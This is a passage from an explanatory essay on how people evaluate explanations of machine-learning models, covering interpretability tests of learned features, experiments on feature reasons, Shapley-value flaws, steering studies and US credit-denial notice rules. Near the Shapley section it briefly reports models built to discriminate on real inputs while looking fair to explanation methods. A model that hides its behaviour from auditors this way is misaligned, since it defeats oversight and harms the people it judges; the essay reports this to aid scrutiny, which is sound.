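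Average confidence varied little, from 3.38 to 3.68 on a five-point scale. People rated their confidence only when they named features, so comparing confidence with clicking scores means comparing two different tasks. With the second type of heat map, SigLIP has the lowest clicking score, although DINOv2 is still next to last. Colin and colleagues report weak positive correlations between confidence and the quality of descriptions, 0.34 for plausibility and 0.30 for agreement. The averages in the table would give about 0.26 and −0.2, so the published figures probably compare individual features. If so, a confident description is somewhat more likely to be right, but average confidence is a poor guide to which model people understand better.

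Confidence did follow accuracy in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, where participants were more confident and more often right with photographs than with synthetic images. But they learned after each trial whether they had been right, which may have kept their confidence realistic. A reviewer who judges a learned feature from nine examples usually gets no such feedback.

### Finding the odd text out

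A language model's features respond to text, and a person can't take in nine passages as quickly as nine photographs. Most tests also start from a written feature label, so a low score may reflect a poor label rather than a feature that is hard to understand. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI, a language model research group, removed the label from the test. They argue that a person can understand a feature well enough to recognise new examples without being able to put it into words.

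Paulo and Belrose's test is to find the "intruder" among five short passages. Four activate the feature, with the activating words highlighted, and the intruder doesn't. Random guessing would be right one time in five. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features from SmolLM2, a very small language model with 135 million parameters.

They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent of the time when the passages came from the feature's strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, while one in seven scored below 30 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing.

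They then gave the same task to language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, ranked the features much as the people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. People usually scored higher than Claude, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that language models don't succeed by using convoluted patterns that people can't see. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, found the intruder only 27 per cent of the time and agreed less with the people.

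Claude's scores on the intruder task had a correlation of 0.84 with human performance, compared with 0.69 and 0.50 for two common automated methods that rely on a written label. Claude's correlation was higher partly because it did the same task as people. A high correlation doesn't show that people and Claude both understand the features, because both may be using the same clue.

The highlighting could be such a clue, because a program highlights words in the intruder at random. Suppose a feature responds to days of the week. Four passages have "Tuesday" or "Friday" highlighted, and the fifth has "of" and "pipe". A reader who notices that one set of highlights looks arbitrary can pick out the intruder without identifying the feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) documents a similar flaw in a test that uses labels. For one feature, a rule that ignored the label and checked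 only whether the middle word-piece was marked got almost every item right.

Another weakness is that the researchers were also the participants, so they knew how the test worked. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human raters agreed closely with each other (0.87), but Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one of them and 0.69 with the other. Two raters are too few to show which figure is more typical. Agreement on one test also does not carry over to others. For image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that standard automated measures of how interpretable learned features are do not correlate with one another, although a user study supported a score based on image captions.

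### The interpretability illusion

Someone can find the pattern in a set of examples and still be wrong about the feature, because the examples show only some of what it responds to. Researchers who studied BERT, an early language model from Google, called this an "interpretability illusion". They found that a neuron could appear to represent one simple concept when it represented something much more complex. The same was true of directions that combine several neurons, the form a learned feature takes.

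The BERT researchers traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the text. Any common text collection contains only a narrow range of the sentences English allows. Suppose a neuron's strongest examples are all about rivers in an encyclopaedia and all about long journeys in a collection of novels. A researcher with only the encyclopaedia would call it a river neuron, and all the examples would support that name. The BERT researchers recommended testing an interpretation on several datasets.

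The image tests don't rule out this illusion. Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues took the reference and test photographs from the same collection, ImageNet, so people could do well with an interpretation that holds only for ImageNet.

Looking only at strong activations can mislead in a similar way. Paulo and Belrose changed the intruder task so that all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. If a feature only marked whether something was present, all five would look alike. A language model with 70 billion parameters picked out a weakly activating passage among four strong ones 51 per cent of the time. But it could not find a strong passage among weak ones, and its lowest score was below chance. Many features therefore seem to mean something different, or something less definite, when they are only slightly active. Someone reviewing a single output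 may be looking at such a case, because a feature on the list may be well below its maximum activation.

### From one feature to thousands

These experiments tested a small, non-random part of each set of features. Colin and colleagues tested 7 to 26 per cent of each model's features, chosen for their importance to ordinary photographs. This suits a reviewer who wants to know what usually drives a model's output. We can't tell from the scores whether people would understand the features that matter only on rare inputs, and a safety reviewer may care about those features most.

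A small sample of features is enough to estimate an average score. In a pilot with 80 neurons from DINOv2, Colin and colleagues found that the averages for samples of 30 were typically within about 0.014 of the average for all 80. They therefore used their budget to test more features instead of asking more people about each one. But with only one or a few responses per feature, they can say much less about any particular feature, and the average can be good even if nobody understands a minority of the features.

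Testing every feature thoroughly would cost far more. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated about $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet, at 30 responses per unit. At the same price per unit, testing the roughly 12 million active features in the largest set from Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $43 million. A large company could afford that, but it would get only a score for each feature, and the understanding behind those scores would be divided among thousands of people.

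Errors also add up when an output depends on many features. Suppose a person has a 95 per cent chance of understanding any given feature, independently of the others. For a patch with 38 active features, the chance that they understand all of them is

$$0.95^{38} \approx 0.14 .$$

If only the three most important features matter, the chance is 86 per cent. The conclusions a reviewer can draw from good scores on single features therefore depend on how many features an output needs. These tests don't measure that number, or whether people know what a feature makes the model do.

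A more demanding test uses all the features at once. People or language models predict each feature's activity from its description, and researchers put those predictions into the model being studied in place of the real values. If the predictions are accurate, the model should work almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose report that they tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results. A description can be good enough for finding the intruder among five passages but too vague for predicting how strongly the feature fires on an ordinary sentence. Across the whole set of features, such errors may be enough to spoil the model's output.

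The set of learned features also changes between training runs. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on each model, identical except for its random starting point, and looked for a reasonably close match to each original feature. They found one for 84 per cent of DINOv2's features but only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's. The features that recurred were about as easy to understand as the full set, with clicking scores that differed by at most 3.3 points. So people can understand a feature even if another run of the same method would not have produced it.

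Participants in these experiments also did not have to learn a set of features. Each participant in Zimmermann's study judged 40 units, one at a time, with the reference images always in view. They never had to remember one unit while looking at the next, or use several together to predict what the model would do.

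## Experiments on giving the reason behind a feature

A person can know what a feature responds to and still not understand its weight. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained classifiers to separate positive product reviews from negative ones and found that the word "problems" predicted a positive review. Readers already know what the word means, so a clearer label wouldn't help them. They lack the reason behind the feature, which can mean the pattern in the data, the feature's role in the model's computation, or a justification for using it.

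### Pattern, role and justification

A feature is predictive because of a pattern in the data. For example, the word "problems" often appears in five-star reviews because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems".

A feature's role in the computation is what the model does with it. These classifiers are logistic regressions that treat each word separately. When "problems" appears, they add a positive amount to the review's score, which moves it towards "positive" even if the review complains of "problems since the first day".

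A justification is a reason to let the model use the feature at all. The word "problems" makes the classifier more accurate overall, but it also makes some complaints look like praise. A shop that wants a rough average of customer satisfaction might accept this, while one that wants to find every complaint might object.

The difference matters more in medicine. Qu and colleagues mention an earlier model in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death from pneumonia. If hospitals treat these patients sooner and more intensively because of their asthma, the pattern is real and the model's arithmetic is correct, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would endanger them. A reviewer who knew the reason for the pattern could see that the feature was unsuitable for that decision, while a reviewer who saw only the weight would just find it odd.

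### Why a visible rule may still be unsound

Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that debates about explanation confuse two problems. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can work through them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't make sense of the relationships behind them. If people can simulate a model by working out the right output for any input, it isn't inscrutable, but they may still not know why it has those rules.

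Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. Anyone could apply that rule, but few could say whether it was sound. According to Selbst and Barocas, people usually make this judgement by intuition, often without noticing that they have moved from describing a rule to evaluating it. Intuition works for rules that are obviously good or bad. But developers value machine learning partly because it finds relationships nobody would have thought of, and many of these are strange. Insisting on causes instead of correlations wouldn't solve the problem, because the causes of human behaviour can be equally strange.

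If many features each contribute a little to a decision, a complete list of them is as hard to understand as the model. Choosing a few is arbitrary when they matter about equally, which is awkward for lenders, who must give rejected applicants a short list of reasons. Selbst and Barocas also warn that people tend to assume the reasons for one decision apply to similar cases, which may be false in a complex model.

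They propose explaining how developers built the model as well as how it works. Developers would record the options they rejected and the constraints that influenced their choices. These records can show that the developers took care, although careful people can still build a bad model. Developers also could not record a reason for each learned feature, because they did not choose those features. They could still document the training data and the tests they ran.

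A description of a rule contains no argument for the rule. Zerilli cites Selbst and Barocas in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* and says that most research on explainable AI aims to help people judge whether a decision is justified. How often intuition fails is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the rule. Selbst and Barocas avoid the word "unintuitive" because it suggests to them a result that is unexpected but easy to understand once explained. The word "problems" fits that description well, so experiments with such words test the easier case.

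### An experiment with puzzling words

Qu and colleagues trained a classifier for each of five product types on 200,000 Amazon reviews, using only one-star and five-star reviews. From each classifier they took the 200 words that counted most towards a positive review and the 200 that counted most towards a negative one.

To find the puzzling words among these, they used BART, an older language model, to estimate whether each word sounded positive or negative in reviews of that type of product. A word was puzzling if BART's estimate contradicted the classifier or was close to even. As a check, all 300 participants first judged ten words each by intuition. Their answers, which covered 600 words, had a correlation of 0.91 with BART's estimates, so a program can predict quite well which words in a product review will puzzle people.

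Each participant then worked through four puzzling words, two that the classifier treated as positive and two as negative. For each word, they judged which sentiment it indicated and listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way. They also decided whether an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence of that sentiment. Qu and colleagues used only words whose removal made the classifier significantly less accurate, so the right answer to the last question was always "yes", but they didn't tell the participants this.

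There were six versions of the interface, with 50 people in each group. One version gave no help. The others showed:

- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contained the word
- short phrases that contained the word, up to five for each sentiment, with three reviews for each phrase
- a pie chart of the shares of positive and negative training reviews among those that contained the word
- the example reviews and the pie chart
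- the phrases and the pie chart.

### How the program finds "no more problems"

The program looks for phrases that make the sentiment of a word clear. It starts with the word in one training review and adds neighbouring words, up to five on each side. At each step, BART estimates how likely the phrase is to be positive. The program keeps the shortest phrase that scores above 0.8. Suppose a positive review contains "I've had no more problems with the brakes", and BART gives 0.05 for "problems", 0.04 for "more problems" and 0.91 for "no more problems". The program would keep "no more problems" and move on to the next review.

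This produces a long list of candidates, many of them nearly the same. The program first picks the most frequent phrase, then adds other frequent phrases that differ in meaning from those it has already picked. It does the same for negative reviews. For "minutes", it found the positive phrase "5 minutes to install" and the negative phrase "broke within minutes".

### What helped

Without help, people judged the sentiment correctly half the time. They both judged it correctly and accepted the word as strong evidence 25 per cent of the time. Guessing would give the same rates. The table shows which interfaces differed significantly from the one without help.

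| Help provided | More correct on sentiment | More often correct on sentiment and accepted the word | Larger share of valid situations | Slower to judge sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example reviews | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No (*p* = 0.056) | Yes | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Example reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

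The pie chart was quick to read and improved both judgements. But people who saw only the pie chart did not rate their understanding, the tool's helpfulness or their trust in the system significantly higher than people without help did. They were also no better at listing situations in which a reviewer would use the word. Combining the pie chart with reviews or phrases raised all these ratings, but only the combination with phrases significantly improved all three measures of understanding.

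The tools complement each other. Reviews and phrases show how people use the word, but the interface displayed 25 reviews of each sentiment regardless of how common each use was, so the reviews don't show which sentiment is more common. The pie chart shows this, but not the reason for it.

None of the interfaces significantly increased participants' reported workload or their confidence in their answers. Confidence stayed near the middle of the scale. Some participants wrote quite subtle explanations. One noted that customers are rarely happy just because something "works", and another that "star" in the singular is less likely to be praise than "five stars".

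### Accepting a feature or understanding it

Because the right answer was always "yes", anything that made people more willing to accept words would have improved their scores. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 features, of which 50 are sound and 50 are accidents of the training data. Without explanations, they accept half of each group, so they correctly accept 25 sound features and correctly reject 25 accidental ones, for a total of 50. With persuasive explanations, they accept 80 per cent of each group, so they correctly accept 40 and correctly reject 10, which is still 50. If the test used only the sound features, their score would rise from 50 to 80 per cent, although they were no better at telling sound features from accidental ones.

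One result suggests that something like this happened. People who saw only example reviews did not become significantly better at judging sentiment, but they more often answered both questions correctly. The simplest explanation is that the reviews made them more inclined to say "yes". Qu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the pie chart, since numbers alone may lead people to accept a feature without understanding why it works.

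The phrases could also make a bad feature look good. The program searches for phrases with a clear sentiment, and it would probably find some even for a word that was predictive only by accident. Researchers would have to mix accidental features with sound ones to find out whether reasons help people reject the bad ones.

The lists of situations are better evidence of understanding, because participants had to write them themselves. But Qu and colleagues counted a situation as valid if it matched the sentiment the participant had chosen, even if that choice was wrong. Someone who thought "problems" indicated a negative review could list "problems with the battery" and get full credit. The measure therefore shows that a person can imagine uses of the word, but not that they know why the classifier gives it a positive weight.

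In defence of the study, rejecting a sound feature is also a mistake. A developer who deleted "problems" because it looked wrong would make the classifier less accurate. The pie chart and phrases also helped people identify the sentiment correctly. The correct answer was positive for some words and negative for others, so a general willingness to agree can't explain the improvement. But the pie chart almost shows people the answer.

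The phrases also explain patterns in the data rather than how the classifier computes its predictions. The classifier considers words one at a time, so it can't detect "no more problems" as a phrase. Someone who thinks it can will wrongly expect it to count "problems since the first day" against a review. Knowing both the phrase and this limitation would let a person predict this kind of mistake by the classifier. Qu and colleagues did not test whether people could use the reasons to find mistakes in individual predictions.

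Participants saw one word at a time, so the study doesn't compare giving reasons with giving a longer list of features. The phrase tool can show ten phrases and 30 reviews for a single word, which would come to 320 phrases and 960 reviews for 32 words. A designer could reduce this by giving reasons only for puzzling words, which BART seems able to identify, and not for words like "great" that are obviously positive. Only one participant saw each word in each interface, so the results can't show which words the reasons helped with.

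### When people supply their own view

People who aren't given a reason may rely on their own opinion instead. Qu and colleagues say that participants in an earlier study invented incorrect explanations for highlighted words. That study, *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022), supports a weaker claim, because it measured how important people thought a word was to a model and didn't ask them to explain why. Its 50 participants each saw 150 sentences from reviews, with every word shaded in red, supposedly to show its importance to the model. The shading was random. Participants rated the importance of one word per sentence to the model from 1 to 7, and could add a comment.

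The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, so people were mostly reading the explanation as intended. But they also gave higher ratings to words that expressed strong feelings. Comments suggest this was because some participants mixed what the explanation showed about the model with what they would have considered important themselves. One person, for example, didn't see why a full stop shaded in red would matter and gave it a 3.

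Schuff and colleagues ran two more studies. One was in German and used a fact-checking task with 25 people, and many comments again showed people adding their own view. The third study used importance scores from a real model and did not find a significant effect of emotional words. But it collected only about 3,000 ratings with ordinary shading, so it could have missed a small effect.

Other distortions came from the display. Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight letters in English, probably because they covered a larger coloured area. This effect appeared in all three studies, and showing importance as bars removed it. Correcting the colours reduced a different distortion, in which ratings drifted upwards as people saw more sentences. Better graphics can help people read a word's weight accurately, but they don't give a reason for it.

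### Fluent reasons that don't come from the model

People may also like reasons that have little to do with the computation. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) recorded people explaining their moves while they played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They then trained a neural network to produce similar explanations for a software agent's moves. The network received the state of the game, including the latest move and the number of lives left, but not the expected rewards that such an agent uses to choose its moves.

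One version of the network received only a 7-by-7 area around the frog as input, which is enough for an agent to learn to play well. Another received the whole board and generated more detailed explanations. People generally preferred the detailed ones, even though these could mention things outside the area available to an agent with the smaller view. For a move to the right, the network's explanation was that a central position gave more time to react to cars. Nothing in the method establishes that this was the agent's reason, though it would be a sensible one for a person.

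Ehsan and colleagues define a rationale as an explanation based on how a human would think, and acknowledge that it doesn't necessarily reveal the agent's real decision process. Its advantage is that it is fast and easy for non-experts to follow. They add that people who need a more technical account may also need other explanations. This tradeoff is reasonable for someone working alongside a game-playing agent, but a rationale that makes a faulty decision look sensible leaves a safety reviewer worse off than no explanation would.

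People can like accurate reasons as well as fluent ones. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that models the calculation behind an agent's choice and finds which variables caused it. If a self-driving car stops behind a truck, for example, a passenger may want to know whether it is waiting for the truck to move or for a chance to pass. In the paper's user study, people preferred this method's explanations to those from simpler methods. Both studies found that people liked the explanations on offer, whether or not these came from the computation, so liking is a poor test of whether a reason is true.

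Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, go further. They call explainable AI "fool's gold" for lawmakers who want transparency, and prefer models that people can interpret directly, even if these are sometimes less accurate. Such models would remove the risk of an invented account of the computation, but they wouldn't supply the other two kinds of reason. The weights of Qu's classifiers still puzzled people, even though those classifiers are about as open to inspection as a model can be.

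### Explanations and wrong answers

A reason that sounds right may also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people. They point out that earlier studies mostly used AI systems much more accurate than the participants, so any explanation that made people follow the AI would have improved their results. In the apartment experiments, by their account, people's average error was $331,000 alone and $232,000 with the model, but the model's own error was only $200,000. They instead chose tasks and examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that following the AI blindly would not be the best strategy.

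Participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave written arguments for an answer to the logic questions. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results compared with showing only the AI's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The written arguments also brought no significant gain, so the lack of improvement isn't limited to explanations that only highlight words.

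One reply is that an explanation should also cover the alternative answer. In a pilot with 150 people, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer for one group and the words on both sides for another. The second group was less inclined to accept wrong answers but performed worse overall. In the main study, some participants saw the case for the alternative only when the AI was unsure. This seemed to make their reliance on the AI more appropriate, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Similarly, in Qu's experiment, people who saw only reviews or phrases for both sentiments made fewer extreme judgements.

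Another reply is that these explanations supported an answer, whereas the reason behind a feature can also show where the feature will fail. A reader who knows that "problems" is positive because of "no more problems" has grounds to distrust the feature in a review that uses the word differently. In the fraud experiment by Bogani and colleagues, seeing the concepts helped people correct the AI's mistakes, which suggests that information people can check against the case is useful. An experiment could test this reply by showing people the classifier's errors with and without the phrases and measuring how many they catch.

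### A feature's score and its role in the model

A reviewer who wants to know a feature's role in the computation can be misled by scores that partly reflect patterns in the data. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, examine a popular family of scores from game theory. These methods treat features as members of a team and measure how much the prediction changes when each one joins. With two features, the score of feature 1 is

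$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(1) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(1,2) - v(2)],$$

where *v* is the expected prediction when only the features in brackets are known, and ∅ means that neither is.

Suppose a price model uses floor area in square feet and ignores another column that gives the same area in square metres. For a large apartment, the floor area raises the prediction by $200,000 above the average. A "conditional" score asks what someone could infer from the known feature. The metric figure reveals the floor area, so *v*(1) is $200,000 above *v*(∅), and adding it to the other column changes nothing. Its score is

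$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 200{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = 100{,}000 ,$$

although the model never uses it. An "interventional" score instead changes one column while leaving the other alone. The prediction doesn't depend on the metric column, so that column scores zero and the column in square feet gets the full $200,000.

Conditional scores can help a reviewer who suspects that a model relies on a stand-in for a protected characteristic such as race. Interventional scores more closely reflect the feature's role in the computation. But computing them involves running the model on impossible inputs, such as an apartment of both 900 square feet and 40 square metres, where its behaviour may be irrelevant. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers exploited this by building models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so the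 explanations made them look fair.

### What activates a learned feature and what it does

With learned features, the distinction is between what activates a feature and what effect it has. Labels usually describe the text that activates it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that readers can't tell from such a label how the model's output would change if the feature were switched off. The encoder's weights determine what activates the feature, and the decoder's weights determine what it adds back to the model's activation.

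Liu and Deng compare each side with the model's own vocabulary, without using any text. Leaving out a normalisation step, they calculate

$$\mathbf{r}_i = W_E\,\mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{w}_i = W_U\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Here **e**ᵢ holds the encoder's weights for feature *i*, and **d**ᵢ is the feature's direction in the decoder. *W_E* contains a vector for each input token, and *W_U* contains one for each output token. Tokens with high values in **r**ᵢ activate the feature, and the feature makes the model more likely to produce tokens with high values in **w**ᵢ.

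Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that a feature has encoder weights (1, 0) and decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). The input token "doctor" has the vector (2, 0), so it activates the feature at strength 2. The feature then adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) to the activation. If the output token "doctor" has the vector (1, 0) and "hospital" has (0, 1), the score of "doctor" rises by 1.2 and the score of "hospital" by 1.6. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the feature would call it a "doctor" feature, even though it raises the score of "hospital" more.

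In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, many features had a clear set of input tokens, but hardly any had a clear set of output tokens. Features with clear input tokens became less common after the first third of the model, while the share with clear output tokens rose to over 50 per cent in the last layer, so early features mostly recognise words and late ones mostly predict them. The input and output results were much more alike in two Gemma 2 models, which use the same vectors for input and output tokens.

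Liu and Deng also switched off features with clear output tokens, one at a time, and measured the score of the token each was supposed to promote. In 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, the score changed more than when they switched off a similar-sized feature without clear output tokens. This is good evidence that the decoder's weights reveal a real effect. But on average only about a quarter of the Gemma features passed their test for clear output tokens, and that share depends on the cut-offs they chose. Other features may influence which earlier words the model attends to, which a list of tokens wouldn't show.

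Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a feature whose label was misleading about its effect. The feature's strongest examples in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". When they steered the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 87.5 per cent without steering to zero at the highest strength, although the label would lead a reader to expect more disclaimers. At half that strength, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of these answers were fully coherent.

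Such strong steering puts the model in a state that may never occur in normal use, so the label could still be right about ordinary text. But the label fails for a reviewer who wants to predict what changing the feature will do. A similar case occurred in Gemma-2-2B, where weakening a disclaimer feature made the model speak as a collective "we" with no loss of coherence. A search of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, including the disclaimer feature, found no other clean example, but steering damaged the text before it was strong enough to change the style. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite earlier work in which features that respond to a concept were rarely the ones that promote it in the output. These studies tested models, not people, so they don't show how much describing a feature's effects would help a reviewer.

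A feature's role can also depend on which others are present. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three, some answers kept their grammar but had placeholders instead of content. A strict test found this in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they disturbed the model equally strongly in random directions. A reviewer who tested the features one at a time would have concluded that the model didn't need any of them to write a recipe.

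## Credit decisions, where the law asks for a short list of reasons

In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must state its principal reasons. Each stated reason is usually just the name of a feature, such as "length of residence", with no explanation of why it counted against the applicant. In 1976, Congress added this requirement to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official commentary on it.

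### What the notice has to contain

According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the requirement applies when a lender refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. The lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

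The CFPB's commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, doesn't set a number of reasons, but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". Some lenders score every application and then have a person review the borderline ones. If that person refuses an application, the reasons must come from both stages, but the suggested maximum is still four in total. This figure happens to match Cowan's estimate for short-term memory, but the CFPB doesn't mention memory, and an applicant can reread a letter.

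The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the CFPB's example, a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so it can omit even the direction of the effect. Most people could guess that direction, but they would have more trouble with "number of credit accounts", because a lender might object to too many or too few. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Such a factor could puzzle applicants as much as the positive weight on "problems" puzzled people in the experiment by Qu and colleagues.

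If the lender used a credit score, the applicant also gets a second list. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Under the CFPB's commentary, these factors don't count as the reasons for the lender's own decision. Both lists can appear in the same letter, so a letter that follows the advice about four reasons can contain nine items.

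### From many inputs to four reasons

To produce the list, the lender first works out how much each input hurt the applicant. Many lenders use a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. Points are only low in comparison with something, so the lender needs a baseline. The CFPB describes two acceptable ones, and also allows any method with substantially similar results. The lender can use the average points for each factor among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or the average among all applicants. The shortfall for factor *i* is

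$$d_i = b_i - s_i ,$$

where *sᵢ* is the applicant's points and *bᵢ* is the baseline. The lender then ranks the shortfalls from largest to smallest.

Before choosing the top few, the lender may merge inputs that measure nearly the same thing, so that the balances on three credit cards don't take up three places. The commentary gives no instructions for this step. Finally, the lender turns each factor into a phrase the applicant can read. Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, but a lender can't tick the closest phrase if it doesn't describe the factor the model used. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) adds that the checklist is sufficient only if the ticked reasons are specific and are the principal reasons for the decision.

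The following example is invented. An applicant scores 128 points, and the pass mark is 195. The rank of each shortfall is in brackets.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Shortfall from those just above | Shortfall from all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 30 | 34 | 55 | 4 (6) | 25 (1) |
| Credit card balances | 20 | 38 | 42 | 18 (1) | 22 (2) |
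| Debt relative to income | 25 | 40 | 39 | 15 (2) | 14 (4) |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 28 | 33 | 13 (3) | 18 (3) |
| Time in job | 20 | 31 | 29 | 11 (4) | 9 (5) |
| Time at address | 18 | 27 | 24 | 9 (5) | 6 (6) |
| Total | 128 | 198 | 222 | 70 | 94 |

If the lender compares the applicant with everyone, missed payments are the first reason in the letter. If it compares them only with people who only just passed, missed payments rank last, because those people had often missed payments too. The letter then leaves out missed payments and lists "time in job" instead.

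Both methods are on the CFPB's list. But lenders also may not leave out any principal reason under the commentary, and in this example, whether missed payments count as one depends on the method.

The applicant also can't tell from the letter how much improvement would be enough. Suppose the applicant gets the list based on people who just passed, and raises all four factors to that group's average. This adds 57 points, for a total of 185, and the lender refuses again. Raising the factors on the other list to that list's averages would add 79 points, for a total of 207, which passes.

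Merging factors changes the lists again. If the lender combines card balances and debt relative to income into "level of debt", the joint shortfall is 33 or 36 points, depending on the baseline, and debt comes first on both lists. This frees a place on each list for another factor. The applicant learns about more of the factors in the model, but no longer learns that the card balances were a problem in themselves.

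### Complex models and the withdrawn guidance

With a scorecard, the shortfalls are exact because the points add up. If the inputs interact, the lender needs another way to divide the result among them, such as the game-theory scores that Kumar and colleagues examined. The conditional version of these scores can assign part of the result to an input that the model ignores, so a lender that relied on it could name a factor its model doesn't score, which the commentary prohibits.

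In its 2022 circular, the CFPB also noted that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it. Lenders therefore have to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. The CFPB concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. On this reading, the duty to explain limits which models a lender can use as well as what it writes in the letter.

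The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gives general grounds for the withdrawal. It wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and it is cutting back its enforcement. The agency also says that much past guidance went beyond the law, but it doesn't name these two circulars as examples. It calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

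The circulars interpreted the requirement but didn't create it. The Act, Regulation B and the commentary still require accurate principal reasons, with no exception for complex models. The CFPB said in the Federal Register that it would give low priority to enforcement against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance, so lenders have less to fear from it. But other federal and state authorities share some of its powers.

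In April 2026, the agency also changed Regulation B itself. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Its effective date is 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

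These changes leave the duty to give reasons in place, but they may make the reasons less useful to some applicants. Someone who learns that the age of their car counted against them might once have argued that this factor disadvantaged a protected group. The CFPB now holds that the Act doesn't allow such claims. Two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

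Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" on complex models in May 2026. His description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the number may be a mistake, and the claim needs to be confirmed with the agency.

### The case for a short list

The strength of the case for a short list depends on the notice's purpose. The CFPB's 2022 circular lists several purposes, citing court decisions and a Senate report. One is to discourage discrimination, since lenders who know they must explain a decision are less likely to make one they can't defend. The requirement could have this effect even if few applicants understood their letters.

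Another purpose of the list is to let people correct mistakes. An applicant who has never been bankrupt but reads "bankruptcy" can tell from the name alone that something is wrong. But a short list can leave out a false record that ranks fifth, even if correcting it would have won the applicant the loan.

A third purpose is to help people improve their credit, and this one does require them to understand what to change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, examine how well a few selected features can serve this purpose. They treat principal reasons and counterfactual explanations as one kind, because both highlight the features considered most relevant and withhold the rest. They acknowledge three advantages: such explanations work for a model of any complexity, don't require the lender to reveal the model,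 and describe what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

### What a list of principal reasons assumes

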